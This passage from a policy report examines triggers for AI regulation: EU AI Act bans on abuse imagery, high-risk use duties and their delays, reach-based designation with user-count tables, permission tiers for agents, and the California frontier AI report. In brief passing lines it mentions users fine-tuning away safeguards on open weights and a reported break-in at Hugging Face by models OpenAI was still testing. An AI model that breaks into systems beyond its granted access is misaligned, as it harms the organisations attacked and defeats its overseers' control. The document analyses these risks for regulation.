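In the recitals, the European Union suggests that a developer could clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and outputs, or set up a way for victims to report images. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of such images. Police investigators and people who test a system's safeguards can still generate abuse material where national law gives them a defence. Without that exception, a developer couldn't lawfully check whether its safeguards work.

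None of these conditions mentions training compute, parameters, revenue or the number of users, so the programmer with the website is covered on the same terms as a company with a frontier model. A larger company may have to do more in practice, because the safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. The main advantage of banning a use is that the ban applies regardless of size. The legislature has already decided that the activity is harmful, so a regulator doesn't have to estimate how capable the model is.

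The ban restricts use by "deployers", a term the Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore be dealt with under criminal law, which the Omnibus leaves in place. The ban should have more effect on the company whose app the teenager used.

The ban may not cover all open-weight models. It applies to AI systems, and according to the European Commission, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A person who publishes only a file of adapted parameters could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply. But the recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss how a developer should respond to misuse, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

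It is also unclear how much modification a developer has to anticipate. A general image tool is covered only if it can produce the banned images "without requiring significant technical modification". If 15 minutes of fine-tuning counts as significant, a developer can publish weights without worrying about what people add to them. If it doesn't, few open image models could comply, because users can remove most safeguards from a downloaded copy. The courts will probably have to settle this. Fine-tuning that an unskilled person can do that quickly is hard to call significant, but a developer can't do much about it except leave sexual images and pictures of children out of the training data.

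The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model and for systems inside very large online platforms. National authorities handle most of the others, including the small apps. They can act against a website that advertises to Europeans, but they won't find an offender who runs a private copy and shares the results on hidden forums.

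Britain has targeted such offenders more directly. In February 2025 its government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse, which covers someone who only keeps one on a private computer. The Internet Watch Foundation wants the law to also require companies to test their models before release. It published a survey of 2,204 British adults in which 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms first.

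### High-risk uses and their delayed dates

Bans suit activities that are almost never legitimate. For uses that are valuable but can go badly wrong, the AI Act has a high-risk category. It covers listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

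The screening tool from the first section, which wrongly rejects one job applicant in fifty, is a typical case. Because hiring is on the list, its provider would have to look for such errors even if the model ran on a laptop. But most AI is not on the list. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its published answers to questions.

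These duties were due to apply to the eight areas from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready in time. That is a fair reason to wait, since companies would have had to comply without knowing what the rules required, but job applicants get no protection from these duties in the meantime.

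The delay also has a lasting effect, because a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but tools for private employers have no such deadline, so a faulty one could stay in use for years.

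Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which its provider states. A general chatbot isn't sold for hiring, but an employer can paste in forty CVs and ask for a ranking. Someone who turns a general system into a hiring tool can take on the provider's duties, and the original provider normally has to help with documents and technical access. Under the Omnibus, the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system should not be put to high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer with duties it can't easily fulfil.

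Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, want regulation to rely more on rules triggered by use. They compare a large pickup truck driven slowly by careful people with small cars driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers. The small cars are more dangerous, and speed limits apply to all of these vehicles. In their view, a low-compute model in a sensitive setting can likewise do more harm than a high-compute one in a research laboratory.

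Frazier and Reddie would also judge a model by whether its training data suit the setting. A model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic, and they doubt that fine-tuning can fully correct this. Developers would disclose the source and age of their training data and the fields the data cover. An industry body or CAISI would then rate the model for particular uses, much as the video game industry rates games by age. Compute thresholds would remain as one reason to look more closely at a model's data.

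This works well for people who want to use AI properly, since a clinic would welcome a warning that a model doesn't suit its patients. It does much less about deliberate misuse, because criminals don't declare an intended purpose and would ignore a rating that advises against attacking hospitals. Nearly every declared use of GLM-5.3 would be ordinary programming.

### Reach in the European rules

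Some harms occur across many different uses. A chatbot that gives slightly slanted answers about an election gives them to students, journalists and people settling an argument, and no list of sensitive areas would cover them all. The AI Act addresses such models based on how many people they reach.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold based on seven criteria listed in *Annex XIII*. They are the model's parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, abilities (including its autonomy and the tools it has access to), reach in the European market, and number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

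That presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so a model with 10,000 business users does not enter the strict tier automatically. The threshold is also low, because it counts businesses the model "has been made available to", and a large cloud platform could offer a model to that many customers on the model's first day. If the Commission treated the figure as decisive, it would have to designate many ordinary models.

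In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". This is an official admission that training compute can miss both widely used models and small ones with good software around them. Yet the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold. It has announced no such decision, and its plans for 2026 set aside the criteria for systemic risk, among other items.

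A developer could also challenge a designation based on reach alone. A recital of the EU AI Act allows for systemic risk from either high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the market due to reach. But the Act's definition describes systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and in EU law a recital can't override an article. The Commission could reply that Annex XIII lists reach separately and would have little purpose if only the most capable models qualified. The Commission hasn't yet tried such a designation, so it's unclear which reading a court would accept.

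### How the Joint Research Centre study would count users

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how reach could work in practice. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot or send a request through a programming interface, but not those who only read an article that a model wrote or have a model sort their spam. Counting such indirect contact would make the number useless, because every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

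They are mainly concerned with biases that many people encounter in the same form. One of their examples is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. This might change a few minds, which hardly matters if the model has a thousand users, but it could shift public opinion if the model has tens of millions. Other examples are a model that repeats gender stereotypes in its stories, one that treats American customs as normal everywhere, and one that misleads people about climate change. Any reasonably capable model can have such faults, so oversight limited to frontier models can miss them.

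A bias in one popular model can affect society more than separate biases in many less popular models. Suppose fifty models have a million users each, and half of the models lean one way on a question while the other half lean the opposite way. Much of the effect cancels out across society, whereas a single model with 50 million users pushes everybody in the same direction. This is the best argument for watching popular models more closely, because their total effect can be worse than the quality of each answer suggests.

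To measure reach, Röttger and colleagues would have companies report how many people sent a model more than a set number of requests in a month. A company would count registered users where it can, and internet addresses where its service doesn't require registration. It would separately count customers who use the programming interface. The duty would fall on whoever makes the model available, which includes hosting companies as well as the original developer. An authority would then add up the reports for each model. In an invented case with a trigger of five million users, the sum might look like this:

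| Company offering the model | Monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| The developer's own app | 3.2 million |
| A search company that built the model into its product | 1.6 million |
| A hosting service | 0.5 million |
| Total | 5.3 million |

The model reaches five million users only when the companies' counts are added together. The sum may count people twice if they use both the app and the search engine, although Röttger and colleagues expect such overlaps to be negligible. Undercounting is a more serious problem. One customer of a programming interface may run an app with a million users, so counting only the interface's customers can give a total that is far too low. The company behind the app would therefore also have to report.

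The proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report its user numbers only if it served thousands of people, and the study expects this to cover hundreds of companies. At a higher threshold, probably in the millions, the number of users would begin to affect a model's legal status. Nobody can set either threshold well yet, because companies publish little about their users. The study suggests collecting reports for several months before attaching any consequences to them. Most companies already track these numbers, so the extra cost should be small.

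It is less clear what a developer in the strict tier would do about bias. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main risks listed in a draft of the code of practice all concerned frontier capabilities, while discrimination and threats to democratic processes were secondary. Some duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, would not help with a model whose only problem is biased answers. Separate, lighter duties, such as regular bias tests with published results, would suit a popular model better. Röttger and colleagues also warn that adding reach as a criterion could distract regulators from frontier dangers, and that some governments regard bias as a political matter.

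### Fifty million users and one attacker

An invented comparison shows what a user count can find. The first model is a popular assistant with 50 million users, each of whom asks it one medical question a month. It gives a seriously misleading answer 0.2% of the time, and one in a hundred of the people misled comes to harm. The expected number of people harmed each month is

50,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 1,000

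The second model has 200 users. One of them tries to use it to shut down a hospital group's computers. The attempt has a 1% chance of success, and success would harm 100,000 patients. The expected number harmed is

1 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

| | Popular assistant | Obscure model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 200 |
| People who intend harm | None | 1 |
| Expected number harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
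| Usual result in a month | About 1,000 people harmed | Nobody harmed |
| Worst result considered | Slightly over 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Above a trigger of five million users? | Yes | No |

The expected harm is the same for both, but a trigger based on reach catches only the popular assistant, because its harms grow in proportion to ordinary use. If the assistant had 5,000 users instead of 50 million, its errors would harm about one person every ten months, and no regulator would need to step in. The danger from the obscure model does not depend on its 199 harmless users.

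The comparison also shows why averages are a poor guide to the second kind of harm. In 99 months out of 100 nothing would happen, and the model's record would look perfect. Röttger and colleagues accept this division, writing that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" but that the harms it does cause are almost certainly happening already.

A high user count is a reason to test how often a model makes errors, but it isn't evidence of harm. Suppose an AI assistant misleads people 0.2% of the time, and the web searches they would otherwise have done would mislead them 1% of the time. The assistant then prevents four fifths of the misleading answers, and a regulator who responded to its high user count by making it harder to use would cause more people to be misled.

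### What a count of users misses

Downloads are the most readily available number for open-weight models, but they are close to useless for counting users. A hosting company may download a model once and serve two million people with it, while a programmer's automated test system may download the same model every night and serve nobody. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, along with social media mentions, search volume and similar signs of popularity. None of these shows how many Europeans used a model last month or whether the number has since fallen. The researchers also reject surveys, because people know that they use ChatGPT but rarely know which version of which model answered them.

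The study deliberately leaves people who run a model on their own computers out of the reports, because private copies are unlikely to add up to millions of users and making individuals report would be impractical. This simplification is sensible for political bias, but for deliberate misuse it excludes the people who matter most, since offenders have every reason to prefer a private copy. Hundreds of people making abuse images could do terrible harm without affecting a count designed for millions.

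The definition also leaves out people who are affected by a model but never use it. If 10,000 employers adopt the faulty screening tool, it has perhaps 10,000 users but rejects millions of applicants. Similarly, a woman shown in a fake nude image is not a user of the app that made it. Rules on high-risk uses and outright bans handle both cases better because they depend on what the system does to people. For a similar reason, Röttger and colleagues set aside the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare and finance, which they consider a different kind of reach that needs separate treatment.

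A company can count users only after release, so by the time a model has five million, any harmful tendency has already affected them. This delay matters less for a closed chatbot than for a hacking model, because the developer can correct a bias within days and each answer does little damage. It matters more for open-weight models, although the large hosts could switch to a corrected version.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Developers replace their models every few months, and because the study counts each version separately, each new one starts from zero. But when a company with 50 million users moves its app to a new model, that model can be expected to have about 50 million users the next day. A rule could use the predecessor's count as a forecast and require bias tests before the switch. It would also stop a company from keeping each version below the trigger by splitting its users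 among several nearly identical ones.

Counting users more accurately would not help with a model that one attacker can misuse. GLM-5.3 might have had a few thousand users in its first week, and the first could have been a ransomware gang. Regulators need a reason other than the number of users to examine such a model before its release.

### Triggers for agents

AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers, have led regulators to also consider what a model can access. A model that can do little damage when it only reads a calendar can do a great deal with the password to a bank's payment system. Counting customers would not have helped predict the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models responsible.

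The European Commission says the AI Act already covers agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission also says a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it decides whether to designate the model as a systemic risk. It calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has sought outside help evaluating their safety.

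Making designation depend on tools raises a practical difficulty, because tools belong to a deployment more than to a model. A developer may release a model with a web browser, and a customer may connect it to a factory the next week. It would make more sense to attach duties to the deployment and increase them with the agent's permissions. A regulator could grade them along these lines:

| What the agent may do | Invented example | Possible duty |
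|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Drafts a landlord's replies to tenants | None |
| Act after approval | Books a plumber once the landlord agrees | Keep a record |
| Act alone within limits | Pays invoices of up to €500 | A spending cap and a way to stop it |
| Act alone on a critical system | Switches circuits in a power grid | A test before use, and reports of incidents |

The model could be the same in all four rows. A small model that controls a power grid would face the strictest duties, while a frontier model that drafts letters would face none based on its use. The operators of grids, hospitals and payment systems are few and well known, and most already answer to a regulator, so the rule in the last row is far easier to enforce than one for everyone who connects an agent to an email account.

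European law already contains part of this, since critical infrastructure is among its high-risk areas. It covers systems used there as safety components, a term that the Omnibus has narrowed. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, the seller of an agent that schedules maintenance at a waterworks may call it an efficiency tool, but if the agent can postpone the repair of a chlorine pump, its failure could make people ill. The agent's permissions would be a better guide to whether it is a safety component than the seller's description.

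Autonomy is harder to use as a legal threshold. An agent may ask for approval at every step, which puts a human in charge on paper, but its user may click "yes" two hundred times a day without reading. A regulator could instead look at how long an agent works between decisions a person actually considers, or at how much it can spend or delete in that time. A company can set limits on both in software, and an inspector can check them.

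Permissions describe only the access that somebody has granted, so they don't cover an attacker's agent that breaks in. A criminal's scaffold running on a home computer, for example, has no formal permission to touch a hospital's network. Rules for deployments can prevent accidents and careless use at critical organisations and limit what a hijacked agent could do there, but they can't stop someone from building a hostile agent.

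### Matching the trigger to the duty

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California Governor Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts regulatory thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of development (such as training compute), the model (such as its test results) and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

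The experts compare the four measures on when a regulator can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute is known early. The number of users is closer to the effect on society, but it is known late and the company holds the data. Test results are the most informative about danger and the hardest to standardise.

The California experts advise against relying on a developer's size alone. They consider compute the best of the cost measures but would combine it with other measures for most purposes. They find risk evaluations and observed impact promising, though practical problems remain. They also want lawmakers to be able to change the number at which a rule applies and to replace the measure itself if it stops working. SB 53 followed this advice only in part, since it has no trigger based on tests or the number of users.

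Their most useful recommendation is to choose a threshold based on the rule's purpose. A ban on fake nudes needs no threshold. A duty to report incidents or to test for bias every few months begins after release, so a user count can trigger it in time. A duty to check for hacking ability before publishing weights needs a trigger that is known by then, such as the model's score on an ordinary programming test.
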